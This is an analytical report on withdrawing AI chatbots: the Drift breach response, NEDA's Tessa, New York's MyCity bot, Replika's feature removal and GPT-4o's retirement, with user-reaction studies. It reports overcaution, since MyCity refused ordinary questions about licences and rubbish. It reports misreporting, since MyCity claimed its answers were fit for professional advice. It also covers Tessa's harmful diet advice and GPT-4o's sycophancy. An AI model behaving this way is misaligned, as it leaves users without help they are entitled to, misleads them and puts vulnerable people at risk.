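| August 28 | Salesforce | Drift's connection to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot, for every customer | The chatbot and its connections to other companies' services |
| August 28 | Google | Drift's connection to Google Workspace | The chatbot and its remaining connections |
| Later on August 28 | Salesforce | All other Salesloft apps' connections to Salesforce | Salesloft's main sales platform, without new Salesforce data |
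| September 5 | Salesloft | Drift itself | Salesloft's main sales platform |

Salesloft and Salesforce acted first, and each says it detected the problem. Salesloft wrote on August 20 that "we detected a security issue", while Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) credits its own security teams with spotting unusual activity. Salesforce's account is plausible because the attackers were querying its servers, but both companies may have noticed the problem.

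In its first notice, Salesloft told customers that it had revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce and asked administrators to log in and reconnect. It didn't tell them that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare later wrote that it had no reason on August 20 to think the revocation concerned its own systems. On August 23 it learned that it was a victim. It then took the steps Salesloft and Salesforce recommended, and removed Drift completely on August 25. Elastic never received a notice and started investigating only after the public disclosures of August 26. Like the office administrators whose staff used Copilot during its email fault, these customers could switch Drift off but didn't know they needed to.

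The advice to reconnect was also risky, because reconnecting gave Drift a new token to store in an environment that attackers had already broken into. No outside investigator had yet examined that environment, since Salesloft didn't engage Mandiant until August 26. Mandiant dates the intrusion from March 22 to September 5, and Foulger reports that the attacker created at least one new user account in early September. No public account shows anyone stealing a token issued after August 20, but customers who followed the advice took a risk they hadn't been told about. They could no longer reconnect after 04:09 UTC on August 28, when Salesforce disabled the Drift connection for everyone.

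Salesloft also misjudged how far the theft extended. On August 26 (the date given in PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Says Support Case Data Compromised by Breach of Salesloft’s Drift*), it told customers that the incident didn't affect anyone who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Two days later Google confirmed that the attackers had used Drift Email tokens on August 9 to read email in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection and told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Google was well placed to discover the email access because it runs Workspace; the evidence, much like the ability to switch off the connections, was divided among the companies.

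Salesforce then disconnected every Salesloft product, including a sales platform separate from Drift, in the broadest shutdown of the episode. Mandiant later found only limited reconnaissance on that platform, and Salesforce restored the connection on September 7. In hindsight the shutdown was too broad, but at the time nobody had verified that the two products were properly separated. Waiting for proof would have meant trusting Salesloft's account of who was exposed, which Google had just disproved.

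### Sixteen days with the chatbot still running

On September 2 Salesloft announced that it would take Drift offline "in the very near future". It did so a little under three days later, at 6 am Eastern time on Friday, September 5. That was 16 days after it first revoked tokens and eight days after Google's warning about all the tokens.

Salesloft was right to cut the Salesforce connections before withdrawing the product. If it had only taken the chatbot offline on August 20, the stolen tokens could have kept working, and customers would have lost their website chat and gained very little protection. The last theft in the published timelines came two days before the first revocation, and nobody has reported losing data in the 16 days between that revocation and the product's withdrawal.

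The delay still looks hard to defend, mostly because the first disconnection covered only Salesforce. Drift's Google Workspace tokens remained valid until Google revoked them on August 28, and API keys until individual customers dealt with them. Meanwhile, Salesloft was running the chatbot in an environment it had not yet secured.

Salesloft could perhaps have disconnected Drift from all other services on August 20 and left a basic chatbot on customers' websites. When Drift returned in September, Salesloft restored core chat and reporting before it had finished reconnecting other services, so the product could run in a reduced form. It is less clear whether Salesloft could have arranged that safely in August.

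### Limits set before the theft

The attacker also stole Okta's tokens. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* explains that attempts to use a stolen token failed because Okta had restricted which internet addresses could connect to its Salesforce account. The restriction protected Okta even though the token was valid, and it worked without anyone having to notice the theft or switch off Drift.

Salesloft had a fixed list of IP addresses from which all Drift traffic should come, and it told partners to treat connections from anywhere else as suspect. In *The SalesLoft Drift Chatbot Is Set to Go Offline*, CX Today doubted that such restrictions would work well, because IP addresses keep changing. That may be true of many products, but it is a poor objection in Drift's case.

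Gainsight, another application that connects to Salesforce, had the same weakness. From late October 2025, attackers stole and reused its tokens, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*.

### What the shutdown cost

Drift customers had no chatbot on their websites for 11 days. They also lost Drift Email and a function called Fastlane. The code that loaded Drift stayed on their pages but loaded nothing, so visitors with questions about a product had to find a form or a phone number, or give up. Companies must have lost some sales leads this way, though nobody appears to have published a figure. A company could set up a contact form in an afternoon, but the form couldn't answer questions at night or identify which visitors were worth calling.

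Users of Salesloft's separate platform lost less, though some of them may never have used the product that caused the disruption. For ten days their emails and calls did not appear in Salesforce, and their forecasting pages were out of date or unavailable. Most of Salesloft's other AI agents kept working from the last data they had received. By the time the systems could be reconnected, their records no longer matched. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) told customers that the company's staff would help each of them reconcile the records before turning synchronisation back on.

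Because Drift held tokens, removing it took work that removing Instagram's @-mentions or Google Earth's image button did not. To remove it properly, a customer had to find every service it was connected to, revoke its credentials in each one and check that nothing else relied on them. Cloudflare went further and disconnected every outside application from its Salesforce account. It then reconnected them one at a time with new credentials, which it now replaces every week. Cloudflare also had to search its support cases for exposed secrets, but the theft would have made that necessary even if it had kept Drift. The work of removing such a product grows with the number of connections, which are also what make it useful. The same applies to the credentials held by autonomous agents.

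Salesloft's own losses are harder to measure. In *The Implications Of Salesloft's Drift Data Breach*, the research firm Forrester expected damage to customers' trust and a surge in support requests, and reported that rivals were using the breach to poach clients, but gave no figures for any of these. Forrester also criticised a "six-month delay" in disclosing the breach, which seems unfair because, although the attackers got in during March, there is no public evidence that Salesloft knew before August. The stronger complaint is that Salesloft failed to notice the attackers for about five months and then told customers too little on August 20.

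The breach came two weeks after Salesloft announced a merger with Clari, another sales software company. Forrester thought the breach might weaken Salesloft's negotiating position, but the merger went ahead. Salesloft and AppFolio, a property software company, also face a proposed class action over the personal information of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with AppFolio's clients (Caulder, 2025, *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*).

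### Whether Drift returned to full service

Salesloft brought Drift back online on September 16, 2025, with new credentials, better logging and tighter limits on staff access. Many of Drift's connections to other services were working again when Salesloft announced the return, and the company promised to restore more. Pingoru's *Drift Temporarily Offline Effective Friday, September 5, 2025 at 6 a.m. ET* (2025), a copy of Salesloft's status page, shows that the company didn't mark the outage as resolved until November 14. Repairs may have been slow, or the company may just have updated the page late.

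Drift's most important connection, the one to Salesforce, may never have come back. When Salesforce restored Salesloft's other products on September 7, it kept Drift disabled "until further notice". It closed its advisory on June 17, 2026, without mentioning any return of Drift, and Salesloft doesn't appear to have announced one either. A chatbot that can't send leads to Salesforce is much less useful to a sales team that works there all day, so "back online" probably meant less than full service for many customers.

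On March 6, 2026, the merged company, now called Clari + Salesloft, announced that it would phase Drift out and refer customers to 1mind, a smaller company whose AI sales agents also join video calls. Salesloft presented the change as a move to more advanced AI and didn't mention the breach. The breach had damaged Drift's reputation and its place in Salesforce, which probably made the product easier to abandon. But a newly merged company might well have dropped an older chat tool anyway, and no published source shows how much each reason mattered.

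Drift was still running that summer. On June 22 a fault kept its replies from appearing on customers' websites for about two hours, according to IsDown's *Drift* (2026). Four days later, TBelevska noted in *Drift is sunsetting* (2026), a post on the forum of the competing chat company Intercom, that Salesloft still hadn't set a final date. Customers could export most contacts and leads as spreadsheets, but TBelevska warned that other data, presumably including records of what visitors had asked the chatbot, would be harder to recover after access ended. The advice to copy the data early was sensible, even though Intercom wanted those customers.

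## Public-service chatbots with and without a human alternative: Tessa and New York's MyCity

A contact form could partly replace Drift, but the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a charity, had no such easy substitute for its chatbot, Tessa. On May 30, 2023, NEDA withdrew Tessa because it had given weight-loss advice. The charity was due to close its staffed helpline two days later. In March 2024, reporters showed that New York City's MyCity chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. The city could have withdrawn its chatbot much more easily, because the chatbot drew on city web pages that anyone could read directly, but it kept the chatbot online for another 22 months.

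### What Tessa's designers wrote

NEDA paid for Tessa's development from 2018. The bot delivered a course called Body Positive, which *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* describes as eight ten-minute conversations. The course used cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change harmful patterns of thought. It aimed to prevent eating disorders, not to treat them. From February 2022 NEDA offered it to website visitors who seemed to be at risk of a disorder, but not to those who already seemed to have one.

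The researchers wrote Tessa's answers in advance and arranged them in a decision tree. In a trial, college students who used the bot became less worried about their weight and shape than a control group, and the difference remained after six months. But scripted answers could go wrong too. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* describes an exchange from the developers' own research in which Tessa asked a user for a small healthy-eating goal. The user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work.

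*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included a proprietary AI algorithm. That claim and the developers' account can both be true if the software chose from replies that people had written. A bot built this way can still give praise where it shouldn't, but it can't generate diet advice that nobody wrote.

### How Tessa came to write its own answers

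Cass, a company that makes mental-health chatbots, ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge. In 2022 it added a question-and-answer function that used generative AI, so Tessa could give replies that nobody had written in advance. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the company had acted within its contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had not consulted NEDA or obtained its permission. Both could be right if the contract let Cass upgrade its software without asking. NEDA plausibly did not know about the change, since its spokesperson was still telling Gizmodo in late May 2023 (*Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*) that Tessa "can't go off script".

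But NEDA had been warned in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder charity, sent it screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the wording soon disappeared, but that nobody claims to have written it. Rauws says it was part of the script, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, says her team didn't write it. Rauws also says that NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative function in early 2023. Thompson doesn't know which incident he means. If Rauws is right, NEDA had evidence that Tessa was generating its own answers months before it withdrew the bot, even if nobody there recognised it.

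### How both services ended in one week

NEDA's helpline had run since 1999 and received 69,718 requests for help in 2022. About half a dozen paid staff ran it with a changing group of volunteers, 90 to 165 at a time by NEDA's count. On March 31, 2023, four days after the staff notified NEDA that their vote to unionise had been certified, NEDA told them they would lose their jobs. The union called this retaliation. NEDA denied it and said that volunteers without crisis training were hearing from too many suicidal people, while new duties to report abuse were pushing up its insurance premiums. The service was overstretched, as it couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts and some people waited 6 to 11 days.

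NEDA insisted that Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline. That was true in one sense, because Tessa was a course on body image and couldn't discuss treatment options with a frightened parent. But NEDA's board chair had told the staff about "a transition to Tessa", and according to Vice, NEDA asked helpline volunteers to test the chatbot.

News of the closure led many people to try Tessa. They exchanged 25,000 messages with it over the Memorial Day weekend, a 600% increase. One of them was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. When she asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, it eventually recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week and run a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

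NEDA withdrew the whole bot rather than go back to the scripted version that had done well in the trial. It had just discovered that it didn't know what its own chatbot contained, and the argument over the snack advice had raised doubts about the script as well. Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the original researchers had checked all of its content again.

### What help remained

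The National Eating Disorders Association's (NEDA) closing notice directed people to a screening test, a map of treatment providers, a list of free and low-cost support, and some videos. Anyone in a crisis could call 988, the national suicide line, or text Crisis Text Line, a separate charity with volunteers available around the clock. People who were not in immediate danger but wanted to talk to someone about treatment could no longer do so at NEDA.

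Another charity took on much of that work. The National Alliance for Eating Disorders' *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023) says the Alliance acquired NEDA's old phone number and redirected callers to its own helpline, where licensed therapists answer. By that November, calls to the Alliance's helpline were up 75% on the year before, and it had hired more therapists and extended its hours. The closure probably explains only part of the increase, because Meta, TikTok and Snapchat had also begun sending users there. NEDA's later contact page, *Get Help*, refers callers to the Alliance and other partners and doesn't mention a chatbot, so Tessa does not appear to have returned.

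So people could still reach a human by phone, perhaps a better-qualified one, but only on weekdays and at another charity's expense. NEDA could also have kept its own human web chat open a little longer. The chat was not due to close until Thursday, June 1, and Gizmodo had received a reply from it only days before NEDA took Tessa down. Postponing the closure would not have solved NEDA's problems with liability and waiting times, but it would have been far easier that Tuesday than after the staff and volunteers had left.

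### MyCity's illegal advice

New York launched its chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The City of New York (2023) promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages. On March 29, 2024, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, published the results of tests it had run on the bot with the local newsroom THE CITY. The bot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, except that landlords can refuse vouchers in rare circumstances.

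Four days later a reporter asked Mayor Eric Adams why the bot was still up. According to the City of New York's *Transcript* (2024), he objected to the description "so wrong" and said it was "wrong in some areas". He argued that developers can't find every fault in a laboratory and that the city wanted people to "kick the tires". A deputy mayor, Maria Torres-Springer, said the bot was a pilot, that updates were coming and that the site carried a disclaimer. Another deputy, Fabien Levy, complained that many of the reporters' questions had nothing to do with small businesses. That was a poor defence, because rules on tips and cash matter a great deal to restaurant owners.

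Adams had a point about testing, because real users find faults that developers miss. But the city could have continued the test with a few hundred volunteers who knew that the answers might be wrong, and sent everyone else to the web pages. Adams acknowledged that a test might reveal enough to justify taking a product down altogether, but no official said how many wrong answers would justify it.

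### Warnings in place of removal

The city left the bot running and changed the warning. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) found that the page now described the bot as a beta product and told users to check its answers against the linked pages and not to treat those answers as legal or professional advice. The bot told reporters who asked that they could use it for professional business advice.

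A warning reduces harm only if people act on it. The warning on the MyCity chatbot asked business owners to check each answer against the pages that the bot was supposed to save them from searching. It made the risk clearer, and the city later required visitors to accept the bot's limitations before using it. But an owner who checked every answer would have had little reason to use the bot. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to leave it online "reckless and irresponsible", as quoted in NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

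The city also tried to repair the bot. At a council hearing in September 2024, the city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, said his office had replaced GPT-3.5 with the more capable GPT-4 over the summer and made the bot decline questions outside its remit (citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said people had still been getting inaccurate answers the week before. In March 2025 the city nevertheless expanded the bot with material from 311, its general information service.

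By then the restrictions were causing new problems. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the bot had refused to answer questions about business licences and rubbish collection on the grounds that it could discuss only city government topics. Auditors who asked the same question twice got a refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second.

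The audit also shows that people made little use of the bot, asking just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. Of the 70 people who rated an answer, 50 gave it a thumbs-down. The technology office preferred to divide negative ratings by all responses, which gave about 2.25%. Neither figure is a good measure of quality, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating and those who don't leave one aren't necessarily satisfied.

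The office claimed the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, but the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August when they counted every question asked. At around 1,100 questions a month, roughly 80 to 170 would not get an accurate answer. Nobody appears to have documented a business that got into trouble by following the bot, though an owner might not know, or might not want to tell a reporter.

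Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, removed it. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the earlier coverage and suggested cutting the bot to save money. At a press conference in late January on the city's $12 billion budget gap, Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the maintenance cost was unclear. By Mamdani's figure, removing it would close about 0.004% of the gap, and he admitted that it was mainly an example of careless spending. By February 4 the bot was gone. A notice said the beta test had ended and directed visitors to NYC.gov.

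New York's web pages and 311 service were available throughout, so Mayor Adams could have switched the bot off in March 2024 with almost no harm to the public. NEDA had much less to fall back on, yet it switched Tessa off within a day. The lack of an alternative makes a switch-off more harmful, but it evidently doesn't determine how quickly an organisation acts.

### Whether a flawed bot is better than nothing

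The best case for keeping a flawed bot is in eating disorder care, where many people get no help. Fitzsimmons-Craft told WHYY that only about 20% of people with an eating disorder receive formal treatment. After Tessa's withdrawal, she told WIRED (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023), "We're losing sight of the people this can help."

There is good evidence that a scripted bot can help some of them. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested one on people waiting for eating-disorder treatment, whose situation is close to the "nothing" in the argument. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, a July 2026 study, counts both that bot and Tessa among the chatbots that randomised trials have shown to work under controlled conditions.

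These trials don't settle the matter for the version of Tessa that NEDA withdrew, because it could write its own answers and no published trial had tested it. People who already had an eating disorder were also coming to it from a helpline that was closing, and the designers had never meant the course for them.

In The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), Thompson said in Tessa's favour that Cass had found unhealthy advice in about 25 of the weekend's 25,000 messages, or 0.1%, and that 5,200 earlier users had not complained. The claim about complaints is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots from the previous October. The 0.1% figure comes from the company responsible for the fault. It is also a poor measure of the risk to each person, since one conversation contains many messages and a single piece of diet advice may be enough to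 do harm. However, many of that weekend's visitors were testing Tessa with questions about weight loss, so ordinary users may have met such advice less often.

Even so, withdrawing Tessa was probably right. Eating disorders can kill, and advice to cut calories may be more persuasive when it comes from a leading eating disorder charity than from a diet website. People who lost the course could still use NEDA's written material, which was unlikely to give them a calorie target.

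The defence that a chatbot is better than nothing fails more simply for MyCity, because business owners had other ways to get answers. Without the bot, they would have searched the city's pages, called 311 or asked an accountant. A confident wrong answer could stop them from looking any further.

### Keeping the people until the bot has proved itself

Commonwealth Bank of Australia came close to giving up part of its human fallback in 2025. In July it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot that sorted incoming calls, and said the bot had reduced the number reaching staff. The union disputed this in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting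 team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On August 21 the bank reversed the 45 cuts. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) quotes the bank's explanation that its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". That is vague, but the bank admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary. Staff could keep their roles, move to others or leave voluntarily. The bank doesn't appear to have withdrawn the bot, so this was not a switch-off. But the reversal made a future switch-off easier, because people who knew the work would still be there to take the calls.

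Before announcing the closure, NEDA could have estimated how many requests it would leave unanswered if the replacement failed. Its helpline received about 190 requests a day in 2022. At that rate, if recruiting and training a new team took six weeks, NEDA would have left about 8,000 requests unanswered. Some of those people would have found another service, but NEDA could have made that much more likely by arranging, before the line closed, for the Alliance to take its calls. When Gizmodo rang the number in late May, a recording said the helpline was no longer accepting calls and suggested the website.

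## Companions and favourite models: Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

Taking away a chatbot is unusually harmful when people treat it as a friend or partner, because they often say that no other chatbot will do. Someone who lost NEDA's helpline could, with some effort, find another charity to call. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion app, Replika, and restored it for existing users seven weeks later. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days and retired it in February 2026.

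OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 because it was launching GPT-5 and wanted the new model to replace the older one, not because of an incident. The removal still shows what users lose when a company suddenly withdraws a model they have used for months, whatever the reason.

### Replika's removal and partial return

Replika lets people talk to a chatbot character as a friend, partner, spouse or mentor. Basic conversation was free, and a subscription costing up to $19.99 a month added features such as erotic role-play. Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their character.

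On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Luka had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), Luka responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play in every country, without warning users. Characters that had flirted back now said "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

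Although the regulator was worried about children in Italy, Luka removed the feature for paying adults everywhere. Better age checks alone would have matched that concern more closely, but Luka may have doubted that it could satisfy the regulator that way within 20 days.

On March 24, Luka let anyone who had signed up before February 1 go back to their original character, including the erotic role-play. People who joined later didn't get that choice. The cut-off was two days before the Italian order. Luka may already have been planning the change, or it may just have picked the first of the month.

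### What the Replika study measured

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. These forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before February 3, and about 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. Because people were posting four times as much, the share of negative posts is a better measure. It rose from about 25% to 38% and stayed above its earlier level on almost every day for nearly a month. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates probably doesn't explain the change.

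Posts mentioning mental health problems went from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Posts containing the word "refund" went from 3 to 321, so a lot of the anger came from customers who had paid for something and lost it. The researchers used software to label emotions, then read 100 of the posts labelled sad. They judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness. In 60 the user linked the sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 to losing it altogether. The software evidently overcounted, but most of these posts were about the changes rather than general complaints.

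Reddit posts can't prove that the update caused the distress, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion, on a scale of up to 100. The average was 8 when the companion stayed the same and 51 when it became cold and rejected them. When the company offered a way back to the original, the average for a cold companion fell to 39, which removed only about a quarter of the increase. People may predict their own grief badly, and the imaginary company made its offer immediately, while Luka's users waited seven weeks.

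In a further experiment, mourning rose from 14 to 21 even when the update only made the companion better at understanding language. Users can therefore feel some loss after an update that everyone agrees is an improvement.

### GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025, and most users lost access to the old model with little or no notice. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o.

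Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers got the model back. Limiting it to subscribers made commercial sense, but free users could have been just as attached to it.

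In September OpenAI introduced a narrower restriction, this time for safety. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could pass it to a different model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users complained that this interrupted long-running conversations.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring the model would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

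The 0.1% figure makes the loss look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that is half a million people. OpenAI also seems to have counted free users, a large majority of the total, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If so, the share among people who could still choose it must have been higher, but OpenAI hasn't published that number.

### The safety case for retiring GPT-4o

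OpenAI's announcement did not say that GPT-4o was unsafe, but the company made the decision partly because the model's potential harms were difficult to mitigate, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*. OpenAI had already listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Wu records that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

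By that November, OpenAI also faced lawsuits from several families who alleged that GPT-4o had played a part in suicides. The courts had not ruled on these allegations when OpenAI retired the model. Apart from the lawsuits, OpenAI had already rolled back the model's April 2025 update because it flattered users.

If safety was the main reason for retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI acted on it inconsistently. It brought the model back after removing it, kept it for another six months and then gave two weeks' notice of its retirement. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says business and education customers could keep using it inside custom chatbots until April 3, and outside developers could still build on it after that. OpenAI may have thought that moving sensitive conversations to other models gave users enough protection in the meantime. The retirement looks most like an ordinary product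 decision that legal and safety worries made easier.

### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts that used the #keep4o hashtag on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 13% expressed reliance on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27% expressed an emotional bond, and about 6% expressed both. Most posts fitted none of Lai's ten categories, so these figures don't divide the whole protest into people who relied on the model for practical tasks and people who were attached to it.

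People who relied on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built their prompts and routines around them. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". People with an emotional bond often saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and considered the new model a different individual, even though the app and chat history were the same.

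Lai also looked at when people turned from personal complaints to demands for rights. Such demands appeared in about 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice, and in 52% of posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed". Only 31 posts were in the second group, and a person who writes "forced" is probably already thinking about rights. Still, the difference suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by leaving the old model in the menu, without changing GPT-5.

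Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories. Of the roughly 22,900 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal substitute. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. Emotional reasons were therefore more common than practical ones, as in Lai's sample, though the two studies define their categories differently.

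In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its actions. In 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in 1% they wanted compensation or a similar remedy. Wu has so far checked only the figures for reasons against human judgement, using one person and 200 posts, so the figures for demands are less certain.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English comments posted on August 8 and 9, 2025, mostly on X. About 78% of the Japanese comments expressed attachment, against 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes this to Japanese culture's greater emphasis on relationships with others. The difference is too large to dismiss as chance, but the explanation is a guess. English speakers posted more jokes and memes, which are hard to classify, and Japanese people who felt nothing about the change may have been less likely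 to post.

All these samples probably overrepresent the people who minded most, because they are the most likely to post about losing a model. They also post repeatedly. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study averaged about ten posts each. If about half a million people still used GPT-4o every day, Wu's accounts were equivalent to about 1% of them. These studies are good evidence of the kinds of loss people felt, but they can't show how many GPT-4o users felt them, and many may have switched to GPT-5 without minding.

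In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) partly get around this by comparing the same forums before and after a change. They compiled 30 cases in which a company altered or ended an AI companion, including Replika and GPT-4o, and analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from before and after 19 of them. To allow for wider trends, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. For several of these measures, the rise was larger when the change cut off more of the relationship or the company gave less help with the transition.

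Even so, the average probably overstates the harm of a typical change. Do and colleagues included a case only if a negative reaction had already been documented or users had lost access completely. They also followed each forum for only two weeks after the change, which is too short to tell whether the distress lasted.

### Whether the newer models were less empathic

Many of the protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations with ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to the AI. Each model went through each conversation five times, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 replies out of 10.

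| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give advice that a professional should give. In one conversation in which a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. This supports the argument for retiring GPT-4o, at least for its most vulnerable users, although the lower scores for advice mean that its successor wasn't safer in every way.

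The test is much weaker as a reply to the protesters. The judge gave all three models a median of 9 for empathy, so the judge may miss differences that a regular user would notice at once. No human experts checked its scores, and Keeman's company sells the scoring tool. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, and many of the protesters in 2026 were comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2. Above all, the models were answering a stranger. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o for a year could notice that its replacement had a different sense of humour or no longer used a familiar phrase, even if both were equally kind.

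Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and no comparable movement formed around it. They say this is because few people chatted with o4-mini, which may be true, but their experiment can't test it.

### Whether attachment is a reason to go slowly or quickly

One reading of this evidence is that companies should withdraw companions slowly and with plenty of notice, as they would any service that people depend on. The Replika experiment and the comparison by Do and colleagues support this. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people, especially the most attached, felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended.

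The other reading is that the attachment is itself the harm, so each month of delay leaves more people dependent and makes the eventual removal worse. Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which a company can still change a model for safety reasons without a severe backlash. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish institute HIIT, describes a study that found signs of increasing distress in companion users' posts, but the researchers say it doesn't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is harmful overall. A systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, notes that the evidence doesn't establish dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

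GPT-4o's six-month reprieve gives the argument about delay some support. According to Wu, #keep4o posts peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, even though OpenAI had given notice and only a small share of users still chose the model. But the movement had six months to organise, and the people who stayed with GPT-4o were presumably the most attached to begin with. The posts can't show whether anyone's attachment grew during those months.

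A company can act on both concerns by closing a companion to new users immediately and phasing it out gradually for existing ones. Nobody new becomes attached, and people who are already attached have time to adjust. Luka's cut-off date had roughly this effect, although the company chose it only after the backlash. OpenAI instead restored GPT-4o to paying users, so new subscribers could start using a model the company had already tried to withdraw.

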